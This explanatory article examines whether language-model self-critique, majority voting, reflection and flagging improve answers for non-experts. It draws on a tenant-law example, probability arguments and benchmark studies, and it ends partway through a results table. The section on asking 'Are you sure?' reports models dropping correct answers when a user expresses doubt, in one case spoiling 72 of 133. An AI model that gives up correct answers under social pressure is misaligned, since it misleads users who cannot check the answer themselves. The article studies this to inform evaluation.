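# When model self-critique helps people who cannot judge the answer themselves

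## What self-critique, voting and reflection do, and what a non-expert needs from them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its answer a fragment at a time and picks each fragment partly by chance. Someone who asks it the same question twice may therefore get one right answer and one wrong one. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to get right answers more often by making the model do more work on each question. In self-critique, the model writes an assessment of an answer that it, or another copy of it, produced. A revised answer usually then replaces the first. In self-consistency, also called voting, the model answers the question many times, and the most common answer, found by a simple count, becomes the final one. In reflection, the model checks and reconsiders within its reasoning before it gives a final answer.

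All of these methods can run without anyone who knows the answer. This makes them attractive for scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on the skills a task requires. People who ask a chatbot about a lease or a rash face the same difficulty if they cannot judge the reply. Researchers score the methods against known correct answers, so a good score does not show whether these people benefit.

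### A tenant's question

A tenant in New York State has rented a flat for eighteen months on one-year leases. Her landlord does not want to renew, and she asks a chatbot how much notice he must give her. Section 226-c of the state's Real Property Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Notice of rent increase or non-renewal of residential tenancy*, bases the minimum on how long the tenant has lived there or the length of her lease, whichever is longer. The minimum is 30 days for less than one year, 60 days for one to two years, and 90 days for more than two, so she is owed at least 60. If the landlord gives less, her tenancy continues on its existing terms until the full period has run. A tenant who believes the figure is 30 days may therefore move out a month earlier than she has to.

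Suppose the model answers her question, which is about a real law, ten times. In this invented example, it gives 30 days six times, 60 days three times and 90 days once. If she had asked only once, she would have had a three in ten chance of getting the correct answer, 60 days.

**Voting.** *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method. It prompts the model to reason step by step, samples many separate lines of reasoning (40 per question in the paper's main tests), and picks the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The method assumes that a hard question usually has several routes to its one right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. That assumption fails for the tenant's pile, because 30 days is a familiar figure and six samples may well have skipped the same detail, her eighteen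 months. The vote returns 30 days, which is wrong, whereas a sample picked at random would have had a three in ten chance of being right. Voting also needs answers that a program can count, such as notice periods. It would not work on ten drafts of a letter to the landlord unless someone could first define when two letters agree.

**Self-critique and revision.** The standard form comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The model drafts an answer, is asked for specific, actionable feedback on it, revises the draft using that feedback, and repeats. Each round includes the earlier drafts and comments. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in the paper's tests) or when the feedback indicates that nothing remains to fix. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a shorter version in which the model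 answers, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again.

Say the tenant's first answer was 30 days. A useful critique would be that the period depends on how long she has lived there and that the answer ignores this. The revision then changes the answer to 60 days, which is a rescue. The model could just as easily approve its own mistake, which Madaan and colleagues saw constantly with arithmetic. If the first answer was 60 days, the model may object that 30 is the usual period and make the answer worse in revision, which is a regression. In all three cases, the tenant reads fluent, confident prose.

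**Reflection.** The term comes partly from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), although that procedure ran between attempts, not within one. A model tried a task, an evaluator scored the attempt, and the model wrote itself a short lesson about what went wrong. It could then see its last few lessons during the next attempt. The method depends heavily on the evaluator. For household tasks in a text game, the evaluator could be a crude rule, such as checking whether the model kept repeating an action. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, it compared the attempt with the known correct answer. In the tenant's case, that would mean somebody telling the model that 30 was wrong before it tried again.

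Reasoning models do some checking and revising before they give their first answer. OpenAI announced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, taught o1 to recognise its mistakes and try another approach. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that similar habits emerged during training, along with a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait". A reasoning model might reach 30 days, write "wait, she has been there eighteen months", and answer 60. With o1, the tenant would see only the 60, perhaps with a summary, because OpenAI chose not to show users the raw reasoning. A separate round of critique therefore has to add something to the checking the model has already done. Reasoning models can also be combined with voting, as OpenAI did with 64 samples of o1.

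### Four ways a gain can reach her

The simplest benefit is a better final answer. If reflection or revision changes the answer from 30 to 60 before the tenant sees it, she only has to believe the result. She cannot tell whether the change corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one, so what matters to her is which happens more often on questions like hers.

The chatbot could also warn her that agreement, the share of samples that match, was only six in ten. That would give her a reason to ring a tenants' advice line before packing. The warning would not include the correct figure, 60, but it helps if she has somewhere else to turn and if agreement tends to be lower when the vote is wrong. If nine of the ten samples had been 30 days, she would have received the same wrong answer with a high agreement score that made it look reliable.

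A critique can also help by drawing her attention to something she can check. She may know no housing law, but she knows when she moved in, and once she learns that the period depends on that date, she can read section 226-c in a minute. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations of an AI's advice improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the advice. They use the example of a maze, where finding a way through may take a long search, but anyone can trace a highlighted path and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that a path works, but a path that hits a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Most explanations do not allow such a check. If a model labels a film review positive and highlights the words that swayed it, the reader learns how the model reached the label, but the label may be wrong even if the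 reasoning is quite reasonable.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend the idea to a conversation in which the user chooses small checks instead of judging a whole argument. A conference organiser who doubts that a timetable is free of clashes can pick one of its requirements at random and compare it with the room and speaker records. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model responds. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure would not qualify. Even a check that qualifies can have a small chance of exposing an error. If one requirement in a hundred is faulty, five random checks will miss it 95% of the time. The tenant's case is easier to check because a single rule decides it and the text of that rule does not come from the model.

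In the remaining case, the right answer merely appears among the samples. Researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of questions with at least one right sample, and the tenant's question counts towards it. A lawyer who looked through the ten answers would pick 60 at once. The tenant would see three different numbers and have no grounds for choosing between them, and picking the most common one would be the same as voting. The lawyer is an informed chooser. For some kinds of work a program can fill that role, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics.

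An answer key can play the same role less visibly. Huang and colleagues pointed out that earlier experiments on self-correction, including Shinn and colleagues', had used the known answers to decide when the model should stop. The model retried only when it was wrong, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Almost any procedure looks good under that rule. A model that guessed afresh each time without correcting anything, with the tenant's three in ten chance of success, would reach the correct answer of 60 days within ten tries about 97 per cent of the time.

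### The test

From here on, we say a non-expert can rely on a method if, without an answer key, it makes their final beliefs more accurate than a baseline using the same amount of computation would.

The test measures beliefs because a good answer can fail to get across. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a trial with 1,298 participants and models that are now old. The models working alone named the relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while people who consulted them named it in fewer than 34.5 per cent.

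Some researchers would rather measure whether people accept a model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld give a good reason to measure accuracy instead. They imagine two people, one right 80 per cent of the time unaided and the other 50 per cent, who share an adviser that is right 10 per cent of the time and whose explanations always reveal when it is right. Both people rely on it almost perfectly, but the first gets 82 per cent of answers right and the second gets 55 per cent.

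Accuracy can also be misleading. If a model is right nine times in ten, anything that makes people accept its answers more readily will raise their score, even a critique that only praises the answer. But people will also be more likely to accept the wrong answers, which is called overreliance. A study should therefore measure whether people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) or just accept more answers. A chatbot that attached a warning to every answer could keep a tenant from believing anything false, but only by leading her to suspend judgement every time, so a fair study also reports how many questions people leave open.

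The condition about computation comes from Huang and colleagues. In their set-up, one round of self-correction takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five, so self-correction should be compared with a vote over three or five samples rather than with a single answer. They also ask that the original instructions be written as carefully as the critique prompt. If the critique prompt told the model to consider how long the tenant had lived there, and the original question did not, any improvement might come from that hint. The tenant may not care what a better answer costs the company that runs the chatbot. But critique is the wrong method to offer her if voting would help her more with the same computation.

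When people do the judging, the baseline should also include talking to the model, since they would do that anyway. This baseline is hard to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tried several kinds of help for human judges, reports that no public test known at the time had shown an oversight procedure doing better than simply consulting a modern frontier model.

### Who counts as a non-expert

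A non-expert is a person who cannot solve the question and cannot check a full answer to it in the time available. This depends on the question and the time limit as well as the person, so it has little to do with intelligence or education. Bowman and colleagues describe their non-expert participants as people who understand a task and mean well but lack some skill or knowledge needed to do it, or to oversee a model doing it, without help. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) considers limited attention as well as limited expertise, and gives the example of a user who asks for software in plain language and cannot reliably tell whether the result works. Highly capable people are non-experts too when they work outside their own field. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that skilled validators working outside their speciality on GPQA,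 a set of four-option science questions, spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got only 34 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

Many experiments on AI assistance recruit people who do not fit this description. Some give participants the source text. An experiment that printed section 226-c beside the chatbot's answer, for example, would measure whether tenants can read a statute. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and had them look for errors in reasoning about school arithmetic, logic puzzles, and factual questions shown with the relevant passages. Most students could have done the arithmetic themselves, although the design is a sensible way to compare layouts of reasoning.

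A time limit can also turn ordinary readers into non-experts. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) covers model-written critiques of summaries of short texts, and OpenAI says a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary. Bowman and colleagues made one of their tasks harder by giving participants five minutes to answer questions on a story of about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They also told participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn from feedback that people don't get on real questions.

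Some participants turn out to know the field or to read very fast. Bowman and colleagues left out of their results two of their ten participants, who did very well without the model. The two scored 84 and 89 per cent, where the others on the same tasks averaged 57 and 49 respectively. The definition more or less requires such exclusions. They also make failure harder to see, as Bowman and colleagues concede, because they remove the people whom a model's help is least likely to improve.

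## Theory: when revising, voting and flagging can help

Revision, voting and flagging all bring both gains and losses. Simple arithmetic shows, without an experiment, how good a method must be before it can help someone who cannot judge the answers, but not how good any real model is.

### Revision

Suppose a model answers a large set of questions and gets a share *a* of them right at the first attempt. It then revises every answer. Let *f* be the rescue rate, the share of wrong answers that revision puts right, and *b* the regression rate, the share of right answers that it spoils. Rescues add (1 − *a*)*f* to the accuracy and regressions subtract *ab*, so the net change is

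(1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this accounting is exact and assumes no theory of how models behave. Revision helps when *f* is larger than *b* × *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a*/(1 − *a*) is the ratio of right to wrong first answers.

A model with *a* = 0.8 that fixes 20 per cent of its wrong answers and breaks 5 per cent of its right ones gains nothing from revising. Out of 1,000 questions, it fixes 40 of its 200 wrong answers and breaks 40 of its 800 right ones. At *a* = 0.95 there are nineteen right answers for every wrong one, so *b* must stay below about a nineteenth of *f* for revision to help. If such a model breaks 6 per cent of its right answers, it loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models,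 which already answer most questions correctly.

Stronger models may also be worse at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that they make fewer but deeper errors. In its tests, 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. A model that rechecks its work often catches a slip, but one that has set the problem up wrongly tends to set it up the same way again. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the percentages matter less than the idea. If the idea is right, *f* falls as *a* rises, even though more accurate models need a higher rescue rate.

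More rounds of revision won't necessarily help where one round did not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if *f* and *b* stay the same in every round and the model sees only its latest answer, accuracy moves towards *f*/(*f* + *b*), wherever it started. With the rates above, 20 and 5 per cent, the limit is 0.8. A model that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.575 after one round and keeps improving, while one that starts at 0.95 drops to about 0.91 and keeps getting worse. Constant rates are a strong assumption, since the first round might fix the easiest errors, but the predicted curves closely fitted five rounds of revision across the models and datasets they tested. If an answer key is used to keep right answers from being revised, *b* is zero and accuracy approaches 100 per cent however small *f* is.

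The rescue rate depends on a model's ability both to notice that an answer is wrong and to find the right one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) separated these abilities by telling models which of their answers to a four-option test were wrong. Only two of the five models then did better than the one-third they would get right by guessing among the remaining three options. Even a critic that caught every error would therefore leave many of them uncorrected.

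The tenant cannot work out *f* and *b* for her chatbot from any of this, or from its accuracy before and after revision. Reitich reworks a result from Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start. The model may have rescued none of them and spoiled eight right answers, or rescued all nine and spoiled seventeen, so the rescue rate could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. To find the rates, someone with the correct answers has to compare the two attempts question by question. The rates also depend on the whole setup, not just the model. When two small models each solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading the other's worked solutions, one fell from 84 to 67 per cent and the other rose from 35 to 85.

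### Voting

If each sample has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *n* independent samples is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. As *n* grows, this chance rises towards 1 for any question the model has some chance of getting right. The average of these chances over a set of questions is the expected coverage.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote converges to the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows, because the proportion of samples giving each answer approaches the model's underlying probability of giving it. If the most likely answer is right, the vote becomes certain to be right. If it is wrong, more samples make the vote more reliably wrong, even though coverage on the same question keeps rising.

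Suppose the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. The remaining 30 per cent is spread over so many other answers that none of them can win.

| Samples | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | about 35% |
| 100 | almost 100% | about 11% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | below 0.01% |

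Voting over ten samples does slightly better than a single guess, because the scattered answers rarely win and ten samples are often too few to show which of the two leading answers is more common. With a hundred samples, the more common answer, which is wrong in this case, usually wins, so the vote does worse than a single guess.

If the right answer stays at 30 per cent but the other 70 per cent is divided equally among seven wrong answers, coverage is unchanged, but a large vote is almost certain to be right because each wrong answer gets only 10 per cent. Voting can therefore succeed on questions that the model usually gets wrong, provided that its mistakes are spread across enough different answers. Over a set of questions, voting accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct. Nobody can calculate that share from theory, and it can be far below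 coverage. For one small model on competition mathematics, Bay and Yearick put it at 45 per cent, against coverage of 88 per cent.

The gain from voting can be counted the same way as the gain from revision, with a single answer as the first attempt and the vote as the second. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this gain as the number of questions where voting corrects a wrong answer minus the number where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It reports that five-sample votes by very small models replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3 to 10.5 per cent of questions.

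### Why samples are a poor jury

The jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives conditions under which many answers are better than one. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes on a question with two possible answers. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority becomes more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If 101 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

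Independence is the premise that fails. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same bad method.

Samples from one model tend to go wrong on the same questions, which limits how much a majority vote can help. On any given question the samples are independent, like tosses of a coin, but on some questions the coin favours the wrong answer. Suppose a model answers two-option questions. On 80 per cent of them it is right nine times in ten, and on the rest it is right only three times in ten, so its average accuracy is 78 per cent. A large majority vote of independent jurors with that average accuracy would almost always be right. A large vote by this model is right on the first group of questions and wrong on the second, so voting raises its accuracy only from 78 to 80 per cent.

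*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, on two-option questions with very many voters, the chance of a wrong majority equals the chance that shared circumstances push each voter's accuracy below one half. If shared circumstances lower accuracy but keep it above one half, a reliable majority only takes more voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem as a tension between Condorcet's two premises, independence and competence. Holding all the common causes fixed, including the confusing question and the misleading evidence, makes independence believable, but then it is no longer believable that every voter is more often right than wrong.

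Asking different models instead of one model many times helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the average correlation between the errors of two voters is ρ, then *n* voters carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Shared errors are harder to explain this way in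 law. On a multiple-choice test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) analyses a further difficulty for the person reading the votes, who sees how they divide but not which side is right. Disagreement alone is no sign of trouble. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61 per cent of cases. The margin is informative as long as the advisers are independent. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and split eight to six, the majority is right with probability 0.845, down from 0.938 before anyone saw the votes.

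The tenant's ten samples gave 30 days six times and 60 days three times. If she treated them as independent advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, and ignored the single vote for 90, she would put about 93 per cent on 30 days, the wrong answer. The calculation depends on how accurate the model is on her particular question, which she has no way to know.

### Flagging

A critic can also leave the answer alone and mark it as doubtful. Whether the mark means much depends on how common errors were to begin with. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's answers are right, and a critic flags 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. For 1,000 answers this gives:

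| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Only 30 of the 125 flags, or 24 per cent, are on answers that are actually wrong. The critic is six times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, but there are nineteen times as many right answers. Answers without a flag are right 97.7 per cent of the time, a modest improvement on the 95 per cent for all answers.

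A user who rejected every flagged answer would throw away three good answers for each bad one. She would do much better to check the flagged answers against another source. She would find an error in about one of every four flagged answers she checked, compared with one in twenty if she checked answers at random, and 125 checks of flagged answers would catch 30 of the 50 errors.

With the same figures, flagging can be safer than revising. Suppose the model replaced every answer that the critic flagged. The 95 flagged answers that were right would become wrong, since each question has only one right answer. Even if the model corrected all 30 flagged mistakes, its accuracy would fall from 95 to 88.5 per cent.

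With a weaker model that gets only 70 per cent of answers right, the same critic's flags are more reliable, with 72 per cent correct, but an answer without a flag is less reliable, with only an 84 per cent chance of being right. When errors are rare, almost any false-positive rate is too high. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 automatic evaluators in use at the educational AI company MagicSchool, warns that a rate as low as 1 per cent can swamp the real failures. If one answer in a thousand is bad, that rate produces about ten false alarms for every bad answer.

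For a given error rate, how often a critic's flags are correct depends on the ratio between the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it flags. Catching more errors is no advantage if false alarms rise faster. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models detect faulty citations, GPT-5.1 catches more bad references than Gemini 2.5 Flash but raises many more false alarms. If 2 per cent of references are bad, 4.0 per cent of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, compared with 9.3 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

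These sums assume that users respond to each flag in proportion to its value, but people may not. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reviews research on workplace alarms, where frequent false alarms can lower operators' trust until they respond slowly or stop responding, while operators who trust a system highly rely on it more. A tenant who has seen three false flags in a row may ignore the fourth. Another may treat the absence of a flag as a guarantee and stop checking things she used to check. Either response could cancel the benefit in the table, and only experiments on people can show how common each is.

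### Is checking easier than producing?

When the critic is another copy of the model that wrote the answer, its flags are informative only if it has some advantage over the writer. The usual argument is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about reasoning. A model writing a proof has to find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while a model checking the proof only has to confirm that each step follows from the last.

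Some evidence suggests that models have this advantage, but it needs careful scoring, because a checker that approves everything will be right 90 per cent of the time if 90 per cent of what it sees is correct. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step. The share of steps they graded correctly was consistently higher than the share that were correct. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models were telling good steps from bad ones at least some of the time.

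The argument is weaker for facts, because a fact has no chain of steps to inspect. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare stating and confirming a fact to recalling a name and recognising it on a list. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it unprompted. The gap usually closed with enough training. Self-checking can therefore help with facts that a model has half learned, but it adds little for facts the model knows well and nothing for facts the model has barely seen.

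They then changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both the old and the new. Laws also change, and some outdated web pages usually stay online. If a legislature had lengthened a notice period, a model could answer with the new figure and, in a separate check, approve a letter that used the old one.

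A false belief that the critic shares with the writer does even more damage. If both believe that the notice period is always 30 days, the critic will approve 30 and may well flag 60. On such questions it flags right answers at least as often as wrong ones, so its flags are useless or misleading. Asking the critic many times does not help either. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that a weak judge can pick out good answers through repeated judgements if it prefers a good answer to a bad one slightly more than half the time and its errors are independent. A judge that is right in 60 per cent of comparisons would reach about 98 per cent over 101 of them, like Condorcet's jurors. A fixed false belief breaks both conditions, because the judge is wrong more often than right on that question and repeats the same error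 each time.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also show that extra samples cannot replace a judge. They construct a case in which every action on a list is good except one, and a model proposes each action equally often, whichever one is bad. Even a million proposals therefore give no information about which action to avoid. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a source.

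Checks of that quality are scarce. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers that need few resources, are accurate and are hard to fool exist only where formal rules decide the outcome, as with machine-readable proofs, running programs and games. Even a good check of an answer's contents can miss omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that models are better at judging a given solution than at listing all the acceptable ones, and that the mistakes in their lists are mostly omissions. For example, "Your landlord must give you notice in writing" might pass every check even though it omits the deadline for giving notice.

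### Criticising the critique

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking a critique might be easier than writing one, and that checking that check might be easier again. A long proof may be too much for a reader to review, but a critique picks out the steps that matter, so the reader can concentrate on those. A person who could never evaluate the answer might then be able to evaluate a critique of it, or a critique of that critique.

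The first test of the idea used only human work. Some of the 32 graduates answered exam questions, others wrote critiques by comparing two answers and giving their own, and others compared two of those critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 per cent for answers to 83 per cent for critiques and 91 per cent for critiques of critiques. Part of that rise comes from extra labour, since people at each level can read everything below it. A fairer comparison is a vote among ordinary critiques that took about the same total effort, and this scored 87 per cent in mathematics. In English reading both approaches scored 61 per cent, so the extra level added nothing there.

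The argument works when each level narrows the dispute to a smaller question that the judge can settle, such as whether line 12 divides by zero. It fails when the critiques repeat the answer's mistake, or when deciding between them takes the same knowledge as answering the question. When the larger of two AI models wrote the mathematics answers and critiques, people scored 69 per cent after reading answers, 70 after reading critiques and 66 after reading critiques of critiques. The final drop is about three questions in 64 and may be chance, but the steady improvement seen with human work had stopped. Another layer from the same model gives the judge more to read, but not necessarily anything new to check it against.

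## Benchmark tests of models revising their own answers

By 2023 several papers had reported that language models could find and fix mistakes in their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues retested this method on three benchmarks where it had seemed to work: GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems; CommonSenseQA, which asks five-option questions about everyday life; and HotpotQA. They ran each test two ways. In one, a program compared every answer with the answer key, and the model revised only the wrong ones. In the other, the model reviewed all its answers and decided which to change. Both versions allowed at most two rounds of revision. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

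| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised alone, one round | Revised alone, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

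Revision raised accuracy in every case when the answer key was used. Without the key, accuracy never rose above that of the models' first answers, and GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell by roughly half.

The first design misled people because the answer key both protects right answers and rules out the current answer whenever it is wrong, which is a large hint on a multiple-choice test. The biggest gain in the table is GPT-3.5's rise from 75.8 to 89.7 on CommonSenseQA. A program that picked at random among the options it had not yet tried would fix half of the wrong answers within two rounds and reach 87.9, so the rise is very weak evidence that GPT-3.5 can criticise its own work. The design does make sense where something other than the model signals failure, such as a game that ends in defeat or a program that crashes, but a person with a question about her lease has no such signal.

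When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own GSM8K answers without help, it kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. The changes it made more often turned a right answer wrong than the reverse. Results on CommonSenseQA were worse because its wrong options tend to be related to the question, so a model looking for problems can usually find a reason to switch.

Huang and colleagues found two other sources of apparent gains. One was a poor first prompt. Madaan and colleagues had asked a model to write text using a list of concepts, and revision had raised its score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. The other source was an unequal comparison. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's arithmetic for two rounds got 83.0 per cent right, against 76.7 per cent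 for a single answer, but they used nine responses per question. Choosing the most common answer among nine responses got 88.2 per cent right.

### The reply

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed the poor results on two choices in the experiment, temperature and prompt wording. Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is. They argue that randomness does more harm during revision than in a first answer, and they set temperature to zero. Wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field" when asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, but switched to "tropical forest" after one prompt told it to find problems with its answer and another told it to improve the answer. When the prompt asked only whether the answer was the most appropriate one, GPT-3.5 kept "field".

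With neutral prompts and zero temperature, reviewing its own answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.92 per cent to 76.00 when it gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49 when the reasons came first. Those are gains of one and seven right answers out of 1,221 questions. Liu and colleagues also tried first answers without step-by-step reasoning. Reviewing those answers with the reasons first raised accuracy from 75.35 to 75.92 per cent, the same score GPT-3.5 got by reasoning before its first answer.

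So the reply does much more to explain the fall to 38.1 per cent than to show a benefit from self-correction. The explanation is also incomplete, because Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, with a prompt saying that the answer might be either correct or incorrect, and accuracy still fell on both tests they used. However, their prompt also asked for any serious problems, which Liu and colleagues would probably count as a push towards changing the answer.

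Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research on self-correction in 2024. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), they argued that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had often led researchers to overstate how well it works. Both teams think the main limit is the model's poor judgement of its own answers, which suggests that revision should work better where an answer is easy to judge.

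### Tasks where plain revision helps

Stav and colleagues tested that idea on five models, without giving them an answer key or tools. The clearest case was SAT, a logic problem in which the model must make a long formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Checking a solution is straightforward, even when finding one is very hard. Revision raised accuracy for all five models. Mistral Large rose from 35 to 65 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76 to 94, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97 to 100. Revision changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1 per cent of all questions for any model.

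Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, were much more mixed. Revision raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 34.2 to 35.4 per cent. It corrected 16 per cent of the model's wrong answers (10.6 per cent of all questions) but made 27 per cent of its right answers wrong (9.3 per cent of all questions). The score rose only because about two thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, on questions that the model initially got right half the time, revision would have lowered its score by nearly six points.

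A third test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, combines many kinds of reasoning task. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily a solver could verify an answer to each kind. Revision tended to help more on tasks rated easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). It made no difference or lowered scores on tasks that needed little reasoning and offered little to verify, such as recommending a film. Revising out of habit can also do harm where there is no clear right answer. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score dropped.

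These are the best results for plain revision on fairly recent models, and they fit the idea that a critic needs something to check against. A SAT problem contains everything needed to check the answer. The tenant's question to her chatbot doesn't include the text of section 226-c, so the model can check its answer only against its memory of the law. Stav and colleagues compared revision, which took two or three calls to the model, with a single answer and left voting for later work, so even the SAT gains haven't been tested against a baseline that uses the same amount of computation.

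### Asking "Are you sure?"

Most users will never set up a critique prompt, but anyone can ask a chatbot whether it is sure. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested how models respond to this kind of challenge, using what they called the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven tasks, and a simulated user then expressed doubt in one of five ways, whether or not the answer was right. On average, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

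Those averages include some forceful challenges, such as a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. After a plain "Are you sure?", the models changed 27.3 per cent of their answers and lost 8.1 points. When "I don't think so" came before the question, they changed 57.3 per cent and lost 22.9 points. Of the seven tasks, the models lost the most on a set of legal questions, about 30 points on average across the models and challenges.

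After being asked "Are you sure?", the models changed wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones (36.4 against 24.8 per cent), so a change makes it slightly more likely that the first answer was wrong. If 70 per cent of first answers are right, about 39 per cent of the answers that the models change were wrong to begin with, compared with 30 per cent of all answers. A user who always accepted the second answer would then do worse than one who never asked, but she could still treat a change as a weak reason to look the matter up.

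GPT-4 was the most accurate model in that experiment, so the figures are old. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four newer models "Are you sure?" after they answered each of 200 mathematics and reasoning questions.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 10 | 9 |
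| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 6 | 72 |

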